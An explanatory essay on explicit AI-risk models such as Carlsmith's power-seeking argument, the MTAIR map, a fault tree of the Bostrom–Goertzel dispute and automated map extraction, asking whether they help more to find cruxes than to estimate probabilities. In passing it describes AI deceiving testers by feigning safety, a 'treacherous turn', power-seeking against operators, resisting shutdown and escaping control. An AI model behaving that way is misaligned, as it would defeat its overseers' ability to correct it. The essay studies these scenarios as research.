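# Are explicit AI risk models worth more for finding cruxes than for their probability estimates?

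## Explicit risk models, point estimates and cruxes

Researchers who study whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have increasingly set out their reasoning in explicit risk models, which are structures of linked claims. Each claim has a probability, or a place to put one, so that anyone can calculate the overall risk. Some models are short chains, such as the six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Others are large diagrams, such as the map of the whole debate in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

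An explicit risk model usually produces a point estimate, a single number such as 5%. Several people who built these models have said that the number matters less than what they exposed by building them, which was the assumptions and the specific claims on which two people disagree. Critics reply that the models make guesses look like analysis. Several groups have now built such models and recorded what happened next, which provides some evidence about who is right.

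A point estimate leaves out a lot, including which outcome it refers to. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% by 2070, which he raised in 2022 to more than 10%. It covers AI systems permanently disempowering nearly all people, where that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked instead whether AI would bring the world's population below 5,000 before 2100. A person could consistently give very different probabilities for the two outcomes.

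A point estimate also doesn't show how much its author knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star, so the evidence firmly supports only 1/6, and as many as four of the six sides could have one. Similarly, a 25% chance of catastrophe could come from an expert who thinks the evidence is complete and runs three to one against, or from an expert who has very little evidence in the same ratio and knows almost nothing else. A policymaker might want to treat those two experts differently.

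### Three people and three premises

Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cy each want to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and agree that it would take three things:

1. Someone builds AI systems that plan and act better than people do.
2. Given that, some of these systems seek power that nobody meant them to have.
3. Given both, people fail to regain control and the result is a catastrophe.

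The chance of all three together is a product:

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2)

The upright bar means "given", so the second and third terms are conditional probabilities. To put a number on premise 3, Ann has to imagine a world where the first two premises are true and ask what people in that world could still do. If she answers for the world as it is today, the product won't give the probability that all three premises are true.

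| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Bob | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Cy | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 20% |

Ann's risk estimate is ten times Bob's, and the whole gap comes from premise 2. Arguing about how soon powerful AI will arrive wouldn't narrow the gap, because they already agree about that. A survey of overall risk estimates would show Ann and Cy in agreement, which would hide the fact that Cy doubts anyone will build such systems but is certain of what they would do if built.

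That hidden difference shows up when one of the premises is settled. Suppose a company builds the systems in question, so everyone becomes certain of premise 1. Ann's estimate becomes 25%, Bob's 2.5% and Cy's 50%. Nobody has changed their mind about anything else, but Ann and Cy now disagree, which you couldn't have predicted from the 20% they both started with.

The table locates Bob's disagreement with Ann but doesn't show why he thinks 0.05 is right. It also works only because all three accept the same premises. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about work with the researcher Rajashree Agrawal, points out that people who disagree often start with different basic concepts, so what one person treats as two questions is a single question to the other. It suggests that each person draw their own tree and then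 forecast on the other's.

A chain like this is the simplest kind of explicit risk model. A Bayesian network is a more general kind, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, without loops, in which each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The chain follows one path to catastrophe, while a network also covers the worlds where a premise fails. However, the number of probabilities a network needs grows quickly. If two yes-or-no variables point to "catastrophe", the modeller needs four probabilities for it, and if ten do, 1,024. McCaslin and colleagues therefore used conditional trees, a simpler kind of network whose basics their interviewees could learn in about ten minutes. An arrow can represent evidence as well as causation, so one could run from "smoke alarm rings" to "fire", because a ringing alarm makes a fire more probable.

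With a single arrow the arithmetic is short. Call the outcome at issue U, for "ultimate question", and let c be some event that bears on it:

P(U) = P(U | c) × P(c) + P(U | not c) × P(not c)

The forum post describes an expert who starts with a P(U) of 10%, then considers a related event and what would follow if it did or did not happen, and finds that the formula gives 13%. There is no particular reason to trust either figure over the other. The expert has learned that their initial estimate was inconsistent with their guesses about the related event.

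### Two meanings of "crux"

Writers on AI risk use "crux" to mean either a claim or question whose answer would change someone's view of the main question, or one whose answer would change how far apart two people's views are. The two meanings are easy to confuse.

The older use comes from double crux, a discussion technique taught at workshops by CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for another claim B that they also disagree about, where either of them would change their mind about A if they changed their mind about B. In CFAR's example, A is "middle school students should wear uniforms" and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. CFAR counts finding B as progress even before anyone has settled it, because the pair now agree on what their dispute depends on. Premise 2 plays this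 part for Ann and Bob, though their views come in degrees. If Bob used Ann's 0.5 for that premise, he would arrive at 20%.

In forecasting, a crux is a future event whose outcome would change a forecast. A typical crux in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* is whether METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, or a similar body will find by 2030 that AI has developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

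The toy example can include an event of this sort. Let E be the event that, by 2030, evaluators catch an AI system gathering money and computers against its operators' orders, and suppose E bears only on premise 2. Ann thinks E is 60% likely, and would put premise 2 at 0.7 if it happened and 0.2 if it did not. Bob thinks E is 10% likely, and would put premise 2 at 0.41 or 0.01. Weighted by how likely each person thinks E is, these numbers average to their current probabilities for premise 2, as they must. If E happens, Ann's overall risk estimate rises to 28% and Bob's to about 16%, so their tenfold disagreement shrinks to less than twofold. If E does not happen, their estimates fall to 8% and 0.4%, which are closer in percentage points than before but twentyfold apart as a ratio. Whether that outcome narrows their disagreement depends on which measure you prefer.

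In practice, a crux in one sense may not be a crux in the other. Bob's view may rest on a general distrust of long theoretical arguments, which is a crux in CFAR's sense, but no event on any date will settle it. A forecasting crux has a date, and researchers can score how informative it is, but it may be only a symptom of the underlying disagreement. It also doesn't have to come from someone who holds the view. At the 2023 Manifest conference, Agrawal and her co-author had half a room write intermediate questions for hard long-range forecasts and the other half judge them, with unlabelled questions from a specially trained version of the language model GPT-3.5 mixed in. On average, the judges found the model's questions more informative than the human ones. The contest was very small and covered topics such as marriage rates in 2050, but it suggests that someone can write good questions about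 a belief without knowing what the belief rests on.

### The claim and the charge

People who build explicit risk models claim that writing out the parts lets people find where they disagree, and that this is worth more than the overall probability estimate. Carlsmith wrote that he hoped "not to push for a specific number" but to lay out the arguments for debate, and he asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly. The forum post likewise argues that a forecast is easy to get but the reasoning behind it is hard to get, and that two people who compare their models can go straight to the point where they disagree.

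The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the probability of AI existential risk are guesses, because there are no comparable past events and no tested theory to base them on, and that stating them as numbers gives them unwarranted authority. They object to governments using these numbers but say they have no objection to forecasting as research.

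An explicit model might estimate the size of a risk poorly and still help people find the cruxes of their disagreement about it. But a number is easier to repeat than a diagram, and a tentative estimate can reach a minister without its caveats.

### "Insight, not numbers"

The builders' defence is much older than the worry about AI. The mathematician Richard Hamming gave his 1962 textbook on numerical methods the motto "The purpose of computing is insight, not numbers". People in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like supply and transport, adopted it, as did people close to decision analysis, which breaks a choice into options, uncertain events and their probabilities. *Information Systems in Management Science*, an early paper in the journal *Interfaces*, ranks techniques for defining a problem, among which it lists decision theory, above techniques for finding the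 best answer to a well-defined one.

*The Purpose of Mathematical Programming is Insight, Not Numbers* (Geoffrion, 1976) is the standard statement of the view in its title. Mathematical programming finds the plan that does best on some measure, such as cost, within given limits. Geoffrion complained that the computer delivers the best plan without explaining why it is best, and that users come away with a false sense of security. For strategic decisions, every model is imperfect, and a manager has to understand how a whole family of models built on different assumptions behaves.

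His own example was a manufacturer choosing warehouse sites across the United States. He compared the full model, which had more than 1,400 yes-or-no variables, with a toy model that spread customers evenly over a flat plane and balanced the fixed cost of each warehouse against the cost of trucking goods out of it. The toy model was badly wrong about the number of warehouses, giving about 41 where the full model gave 24. But it was very good at predicting the effects of changed conditions. It predicted that a 13% rise in outbound freight rates would raise the best number of warehouses from 26 to 28.2, and the full model gave 28. For a 5% cut in fixed costs, it predicted 24.9, and the full model gave 25.

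This is a very clear example of a model with a bad number and a good insight. Geoffrion knew that the insight was good because he could check it against the full model. Nobody has a full model of AI catastrophe, so insights into AI risk have to be tested some other way.

*Modeling for insights, not numbers* (Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney, 1982) reports a common view among students of energy policy that preoccupation with the detailed output of large computer models had kept those models from influencing key decisions. This suggests that we can judge a model's worth by looking at what people did with it.

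### Four tests

Four questions can be put to any explicit model of AI risk:

1. Did it locate a disagreement that was not already known?
2. Did the participants' beliefs move?
3. Did anyone decide differently?
4. Could discussion without a model have done as much?

The first test is harder to pass than it looks. Everyone who follows the debate already knows that people disagree about whether AI systems will seek power, so a model that only identifies that disagreement adds nothing new. A model passes if it rules out a supposed disagreement, as the table does for Ann and Bob on timing, or reveals one that nobody had noticed, as it does for Ann and Cy.

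Changes in people's beliefs are easy to measure but also easy to misinterpret. A model can be useful without changing anyone's beliefs if it helps two people understand exactly why they disagree. It can also change beliefs for bad reasons, and when the outcome is decades away, there is no quick way to check whether the new beliefs are more accurate. A changed decision is stronger evidence that the model mattered to someone, but a bad model can also mislead a funder or a government.

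The last question is skipped most often. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard event that involved no modelling. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks the danger is grave, gave a 13-minute talk and then took questions from Kestin and the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Twenty-nine people moved up and six moved down. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. The audience had chosen to come, and some may have felt a pull to agree with the speaker, so the result doesn't measure how persuadable people are in general. But it does show that about an hour of talk can shift estimates, at least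 among newcomers, so a similar shift after a modelling exercise is not enough to show that the model caused it.

Finding disagreements may not require an explicit risk model. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the premises in written records of AI risk debates by type. In the debates about existential risk, causal claims made up 29% of all premises but 37% of the points where the two sides diverged. Forecasts made up 11% of all premises and 25% of those points, while plain factual claims made up 39% and 19%. Nobody in those debates had to assign a probability. A fair trial of a risk model would give two similar groups the same number of hours on the same question, with one group using the model and the other only discussion.

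## MTAIR: mapping the debate about AI risk

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to map the whole debate about AI catastrophe in one diagram and planned to add probabilities later. It came after two smaller efforts, one that quantified a dispute between two people and another that diagrammed many disputes without numbers.

### Bostrom and Goertzel on a fault tree

Engineers often study accidents with a fault tree. They start from an unwanted "top event", such as damage to a reactor's core, and work back through the combinations of component failures, human errors and outside events that could cause it, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains. Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). Their top event was a catastrophe in which an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent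 than people, takes control from humanity.

A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, applied a simplified version of the tree to a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom had argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that such an AI could easily be disastrous, and Goertzel had published two replies. The simplified tree has six conditions, and a catastrophe needs all of them, so its probability is the product of six probabilities. Three of the conditions are that a self-improving AI is possible, that someone builds one, and that nothing else deters it. Baum and colleagues set these three probabilities to 1 because the dispute did not concern them. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about the other three conditions.

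- **Containment fails.** Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well because it has worked out that people would otherwise reprogram it, and pursues its real goals once it is strong enough. Goertzel thinks a weak AI would be a bad liar and would give itself away before it learned to deceive anyone.
- **People fail to give the AI safe goals.** Bostrom argues that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is easier to build in than human values. Goertzel takes up the reply that human values are harder to learn than most things, but that AI systems are getting good at learning complicated things.
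- **The AI fails to give itself safe goals.** Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals, since its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may end up with the same values, which might be ones people could live with.

Baum and colleagues then chose a probability to represent each man's position on each condition. The last column below divides Bostrom's figure by Goertzel's.

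| | Bostrom | Goertzel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| People fail to give safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 5.1 |

The three ratios multiply to the fivefold gap at the bottom of the table, so their sizes show how much each dispute contributes to it. The treacherous turn is probably the best known of these ideas, but it matters least on these numbers. If Goertzel adopted Bostrom's figure for containment, his estimate would rise only from 10% to 12%. It would rise to 22.5% if he instead adopted Bostrom's figure for whether people can give an AI safe goals.

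But neither man supplied the numbers. Baum and colleagues made the gap on containment small because they thought containment also depended on other things, such as how fast the AI improves, so the ranking is largely their own judgment. They also remark that the two men would seem to agree that the risk is major, since even 10% is very high. But the two men seem to agree only because Baum and colleagues set three of the six probabilities to 1, and they concede that one of those three, the chance that anyone builds a self-improving AI, is probably far below 1. They say they made their estimates with little effort and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

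The total was also a poor guide to what its authors believed. They sided mostly with Goertzel on the first two conditions and with Bostrom on the third, which gave 25%, but weighting the two men equally on everything gave almost the same total, 26%.

They concluded that the details of their analysis were more instructive than its numbers. The best support for this is a passage on confinement, which doesn't depend on numbers. Bostrom wanted to isolate the people building a superintelligence from the rest of the world, while Goertzel thought an open project would be safer. On the tree, strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also stop the AI from learning human values, which would make unsafe goals more likely. So the two men may be looking at different effects of the same measure, and settling the matter requires finding out which effect is larger. Goertzel had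 already set out the three disagreements in prose, and the tree linked two of them to a practical decision.

### From a diagram of hypotheses to a model

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah mapped the main hypotheses in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Their map showed some of the field's cruxes and how they were related, with a short explanation, but it was an informal drawing that nobody could use for calculations.

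Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led MTAIR, a project to extend this map and turn it into a quantitative model. Cottier joined the team. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund in the effective altruism movement, later supported part of the work. The team presented a preliminary version in eight posts beginning in July 2021, collected in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021).

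The map centres on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly AI that can do almost all the economically useful mental work that people do. The map's top level consists of modules, each of which expands into its own smaller diagram.

| Part of the map | Modules | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hardware, AI progress, neuroscience, the race to HLMI, analogies and general priors | What is likely to speed up or slow down AI, and what evolution and other precedents suggest |
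| Middle | Paths to HLMI, takeoff, mesa-optimization | How HLMI arrives, how suddenly it improves, and whether training produces systems with goals of their own |
| Safety work | Several research agendas | Whether people can align HLMI in advance or correct it as they go |
| Outputs | Catastrophically misaligned HLMI, loss of control | How things go wrong |

The two outputs are different kinds of disaster. In the first, one AI or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and causes an existential catastrophe. The second includes failures in which people gradually lose control without any one actor taking over.

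Most nodes in a module are variables, each representing a hypothesis, a crux or a quantity of interest. Small square nodes show where a conclusion needs all of several conditions (AND), any one of them (OR), or the absence of one (NOT). Copies of a node, called aliases, let the team use the same variable in several diagrams without drawing an arrow across the whole map.

Every arrow in MTAIR means that the first node gives information about the second, whether or not it causes the second. For example, the way human intelligence evolved is evidence about how quickly machine intelligence might improve, so the team connected the module on analogies to the one on takeoff, even though human evolution will not cause an AI to improve quickly. If the team had used only causal arrows, it would have had to leave out much of what people in this debate argue about.

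The drawback of this choice is that an arrow representing evidence lets you work out what to believe if you learn something, but not what would happen if you changed it. For example, a ringing smoke alarm is evidence of a fire, but taking out its battery does nothing to the fire. MTAIR was supposed to help people choose between safety agendas, which requires the arrows leading from an agenda to a catastrophe to be causal. The team said that some of its arrows were causal, but a reader has to know the subject to tell which.

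The team planned to estimate the probability of catastrophe with Monte Carlo sampling, which means running a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Experts would give a probability for each uncertain node, or a range in which some values were more likely than others. In each run, the computer would draw a value for every input, follow the arrows to calculate everything that depended on those values, and record the outcome. The model's estimate would be the share of thousands of runs that ended in catastrophe. Users could use the views of some experts, take a weighted average of several, or enter their own. They could also ask what-if questions, such as how much the value of a line of safety research would change if hardware improved faster than expected.

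### From agency to catastrophe

One path through the map shows how the answer to one dispute affects others. It begins with whether HLMI will be agentive, meaning that it would pursue goals instead of just answering what people ask. An agentive system might try to modify itself or design a successor, but whether it could succeed at either is a separate dispute. If it could, each version might build a better one, which makes a very fast takeoff more likely. A fast takeoff changes the chance of catastrophe because people have less time to notice and fix a problem.

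An example with invented numbers shows what quantifying this path would add. Suppose two researchers disagree only about whether HLMI will be agentive, which one thinks is 90% likely and the other 10%. Both think there is a 50% chance that an AI could redesign itself. Both put the chance of a fast takeoff at 50% if HLMI is agentive and can redesign itself, and at 10% otherwise. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 40% after a fast takeoff and 10% after a slow one. The first researcher would then get a 28% chance of a fast takeoff and an 18.4% chance of catastrophe, and the second would get 12% and 13.6%.

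They have nearly opposite views on a famous question, but along this path their disagreement hardly matters. (Agency could matter in other ways. For example, an agentive AI might seek power without redesigning itself, and adding that path would widen the gap.) You couldn't learn this from the map without numbers, because the arrows show only that agency leads to catastrophe, and whether it is a crux depends on how strong each link is. Someone who only wants to find cruxes therefore still needs rough probabilities for the links, even if they have no use for the total probability.

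### Sorting cards before asking for numbers

The team thought it was too early to ask experts for those probabilities, because experts often mean different things by the same word. Asking when HLMI will arrive is of little use if the people answering disagree about what it is or reject the concept. Asking whether mesa-optimizers will emerge is even more difficult. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, possibly not the one its makers had in mind. Researchers don't all define the term the same way, and those who aren't already worried about the problem may not know it well enough to answer. In that case, a survey would mostly collect the views of people who are already worried.

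Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble therefore adapted pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. An expert gets a set of cards with terms from AI safety and groups them in whatever way seems useful, explaining the reasons aloud. The expert can add missing terms and copy a card that belongs in two groups. The interviewer asks what holds a group together, how the groups are related and whether other people would agree. Comparing the results from several experts should show where their concepts differ, before anyone has given a probability.

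The team acknowledged that they had not found a clear way to summarise the results other than long qualitative discussion. This is a weakness of the method, because thirty piles of cards are harder to compare than a table of probabilities.

The team wanted to separate disagreements about fundamentals from disagreements about quantities. An example of the first is whether AI will be aligned by default or whether very few possible AIs are aligned. An example of the second is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030 against 90% confidence that it won't come before 2050. The team admitted that these examples might be obvious, and that "it is unclear whether others exist which are less so". This matters because the project was meant to expose hidden disagreements, and in 2021 the team could not promise that it would find any new ones with the map.

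The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties" in the model, which are doubts that don't belong to any node. These include how reliable long-range forecasts are, how good the experts' answers are, whether the team drew the map correctly, and what nobody has thought of. For example, a user who distrusts long-range forecasting could give less weight to all of the model's outputs.

These doubts could easily outweigh the rest of the model. Suppose the map gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, but you give it only 30% of the weight and would otherwise guess 5%. Your combined estimate is 9.5%. Giving the map 60% of the weight would raise that to 14%. To get the same increase while keeping the weight at 30%, you would have to raise the map's output from 20% to 35%. One judgment about how far to trust such work might therefore affect the final number more than all the work on hardware, takeoff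 and alignment. This is a reason to ignore the total, but the map could still help find out why two people disagree.

### What the team carried out

The map exists, and so does software that can run it. In 2021, however, the team had tried its card sorting internally but not with outside experts, and was still mostly planning the conversion to a quantitative model. The abstract of the 2022 summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, describes an initial implementation that "can incorporate probability estimates", which refers to what the software allows. There seems to have been no later round of expert elicitation, evaluation by a funder or documented decision based on the map.

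*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis by Valentin Jakob Meyer, credits MTAIR with structured expert interviews and a sensitivity analysis that revealed which questions mattered, but the team's own posts describe this kind of work as future work. The chapter also reproduces another MTAIR product, a diagram from a software demonstration. The diagram combines Carlsmith's argument as the "inside view", an estimate reasoned from how AI might develop, with "outside views" such as how often new technologies have transformed the world. It also shows only a structure, with no estimates.

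Reader feedback was meant to serve as a form of elicitation, and Davidmanheim calls it a critical secondary goal of the posts. The eight posts drew only 26 comments on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, and four drew none, including the introduction and the post on elicitation. Some discussion took place on the sister site LessWrong, where a reader of the elicitation post asked whether the model was available and learned that it was, privately. Trying the map took some effort because it ran in Analytica, a commercial modelling program whose free version ran only on Windows and could edit only small models.

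In 2021, MTAIR's builders wrote that their conceptual model might turn out to be worth more than any numbers they got from it. In the same sentence they allowed that their planned work on experts' concepts might not be useful either. They called this a critical question and hoped that feedback from their own team, outside advisers and decision makers in the effective altruism movement would resolve it. A year later, the abstract of the summary report described the benefit this way: "we hope to enable better discussions and debates about the issues involved".

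Neither statement is a finding, because MTAIR's builders never had estimates to compare with the map and so could not say which was worth more. For the same reason, MTAIR does not show that a model's structure is more useful than its numbers, though it is sometimes taken as an example of this.

MTAIR did lead to some later work. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Gruetzemacher went on to compare full Bayesian networks with simpler conditional trees as sources of questions for forecasting tournaments. Others have since tried to address MTAIR's two practical obstacles, which were that few people could use the map and that it took a very long time to make.

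### A map that readers can fill in

Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a much smaller map, which a group at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, put on a public website. It has four branching points: whether AI makes the danger worse, whether most of that danger comes from one AI or several, whether that one AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing, and whether it expects the danger to come about. Users enter their own probability for each, and the site calculates their overall risk.

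The site also finds cruxes automatically by comparing two people's sets of probabilities. It replaces the first person's value at one node with the second's and calculates how far the first person's total moves towards the second's. Then it does the same in the other direction. In Herrington's example, A thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in worlds with several powerful AIs, and B thinks 15%. Adopting B's figure would move A's total 2.2 percentage points towards B's, and adopting A's would move B's total 2.4 points towards A's. Some swaps widen the gap, because if A is more pessimistic than B overall but more optimistic at one node, adopting B's value there makes A even more pessimistic.

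The calculation is the same one that ranks the disputes between Bostrom and Goertzel, and it has the same weakness when someone else fills in a person's numbers. The site offers ready-made worldviews for prominent people in the debate, but an AI generated them from public statements, and those people have not endorsed them.

Building the map changed its builders' own views. While dividing up the possible worlds, they noticed they had been assuming that a dangerous AI would intend to be dangerous. They had not thought much about powerful, otherwise well-aligned AIs that make mistakes, and they came to consider this scenario considerably more likely than before. The result is small and self-reported, but MTAIR's posts report nothing like it. It came from having to cover every case and involved no calculated probability.

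Readers objected to the choice of nodes. One thought it basically irrelevant whether the AI had a model of the catastrophe, and wanted questions about how fast takeoff would be, whether current alignment techniques would keep working and whether governments would take the risk seriously. Another cared most about whether there would be a strong treaty banning such AI. The builders had wanted a structure everyone could accept, so they split the possibilities in ways that are true by definition, such as whether or not AI makes the danger worse. They conceded that parts of such a structure would be "absolutely meaningless to some people and essential to others". It may also leave out the things people disagree about, and the crux analysis can't include a crux that isn't in the structure.

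Trees also reflect the interests of the people who draw them. In *are we locked into p doom*, a participant in a project at the same camp recalls a tree with about a dozen nodes on the AI's abilities and two on the outside world, one of which was "sustained capacity for development". The participant thought both outside-world nodes could reasonably count as already certain, which made giving them probabilities almost meaningless.

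### Extracting maps with language models

In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) estimates that each MTAIR-style model took between 200 and 400 hours of expert work, and tries to replace most of that work with language models. Meyer's system, AMTAIR, turns a text about AI risk into a Bayesian network of its argument.

In a first attempt to do this in one step, about half the nodes were subtly wrong, several causes and effects were reversed, and repeated runs gave different structures. Meyer therefore split the task into two stages. In the first, a language model (a version of GPT-4 or Claude, since superseded) lists the claims in the text and which ones influence which, in an indented outline that a person can check. In the second, the system generates a question for every probability the network needs and looks for answers in the text.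 It uses stated numbers directly and converts phrases such as "very likely" into numbers (in this case, about 0.85). Where the text gives no clue, the system assumes as little as possible, which means 50% for a yes-or-no question. In a model of catastrophe, 50% may be much higher or lower than anything the writer believed, although Meyer describes this default as conservative.

The first worked example in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* is a short text about a lawn: rain makes the grass wet, so does the sprinkler, and people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. AMTAIR got the structure right, but the text contains none of the probabilities in the network: a 20% chance of rain, a 1% chance that the sprinkler runs if it rains, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. These probabilities imply that the sprinkler runs 32.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.01 +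 0.8 × 0.4), but the table of results gives 44.8% for the sprinkler and 32.2% for wet grass. The two figures seem to be swapped, even though the network has only three nodes. A program working from the conditional probabilities would still calculate correctly, but a person reading the table would be misled.

The main test was Carlsmith's argument, from which AMTAIR produced a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows. *Appendix M* of the thesis reports the system's general accuracy. On well-structured arguments it scored 0.75 to 0.80 for structure, where 1 means it found everything it should have and nothing else. On informal blog posts it did about 20% worse. Its probabilities came within 0.15 of experts' estimates in 70% of cases.

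A margin of 0.15 allows large errors. If an expert says 5% and the system gives 20%, that counts as a success, although the second probability is four times the first. Errors can also compound along a chain of premises. Six premises at 0.6 each give an overall probability of 4.7%. The result falls to 0.8% if all six are 0.15 too low and rises to 17.8% if all six are 0.15 too high. Errors will rarely all go the same way, but every one of these extractions would pass the test.

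People have the same difficulty. *Appendix M* compares the arguments that two people independently extracted by hand from the same texts. They agreed on roughly 85% of the main causal relationships, but the correlation between their probabilities was only about 0.6. One text was a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk, for instance by undermining political decisions or helping repressive governments. It contains few explicit probabilities, and *Appendix N* reports that the two readers' estimates differed by 20 to 30 percentage points. Two readers are a very small sample, but this is some of the most direct evidence for the builders' preference for structure. It suggests that a written argument makes its structure fairly clear and leaves its probabilities rather unclear.

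But the evidence doesn't show that the structure is what divides people. The two readers were trying to reconstruct one author's argument. Rival experts may disagree about the structure as well, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that both the structure and the key values of catastrophic AI risk scenarios are contested. Some disagreements don't fit in a network. *Why They Disagree* examines a dispute between a sceptic and someone who expected AI to escape human control. It traces their conflicting forecasts about an escaped AI to a disagreement over whether arguments about existential risk have any testable content. A Bayesian network has nodes for the forecasts but no obvious place for a dispute about what counts as evidence.

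*Appendix M* puts the speedup at 50 to 100 times. The two readers needed four to six hours for the Bucknall paper, and Meyer expected AMTAIR to need less than two minutes, though this was a projection, not a timed run. If the figures are even roughly right, a first draft of a map now takes almost no time, and newer models probably produce a better one. Somebody could map fifty authors' views and compare them, which was never realistic by hand.

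However, MTAIR's 200 to 400 hours included consulting experts, eliciting probabilities and checking the result as well as drafting, and reading texts faster doesn't replace that other work. *Discussion*, the thesis's chapter on its limits, says that AMTAIR misses connections a writer leaves unstated, and recommends that people check the structure before the system adds probabilities. In the system's favour, the chapter also notes that when AMTAIR can't tell whether one claim supports another or is merely related to it, the original text is often ambiguous too, and human readers tend to overlook the ambiguity.

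Automation makes maps much easier to produce, but it could remove much of their benefit if people learn mainly by making them. The group that noticed its assumption about what dangerous AIs want changed its mind through the exercise of making a map. Meyer reports that researchers began using the extracted outlines without any probabilities, which suggests that a finished map has some value to people who didn't make it. The thesis does not test whether such maps help people coordinate, and leaves that to future work.

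## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate and its reviewers

MTAIR's team never got as far as asking outside experts for numbers. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report has a much simpler structure, but he gave a probability for each of its six premises, and Open Philanthropy then asked outside readers to do the same. Most of their answers are public, so anyone can see where they disagreed with him and look for signs that he changed his mind.

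### The argument

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and it understands what it could do with power over people. Power helps with almost any objective, so if the objectives are flawed, the system has a reason to seek power that nobody meant it to have. Unlike a crashed plane, it might also resist the people dealing with the failure.

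Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies them as it goes.

| | Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
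| 4 | Some systems in use do seek power this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, such as someone building an APS system out of scientific curiosity.

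Carlsmith explains the individual figures only briefly. The 65% for premise 1 came from forecasts of AI progress that the report doesn't discuss. For premise 3, he thought a system might pass its tests by pretending to be safe, but that this was a fairly specific behaviour and developers would be looking for it. For premise 4, he expected smaller failures first, as "warning shots" that would give people a chance to respond, but he was pessimistic about international coordination. He put premise 5 at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control.

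Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought they would communicate his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier to disagree with him productively. He also said the premises were too imprecise for a prediction market. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He added that most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI, which probably affected his judgment.

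However, his main conclusion was about the size of the total risk, which he called "disturbingly substantive". The range he reported supports that conclusion only for readers who think even a 1% risk is too much.

Other people have used Carlsmith's premises without his figures. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a later essay, gives each premise a range of probabilities, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the claims it examines to the premises.

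### Twelve reviews

Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their comments. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares have all worked or written on the risks of advanced AI, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

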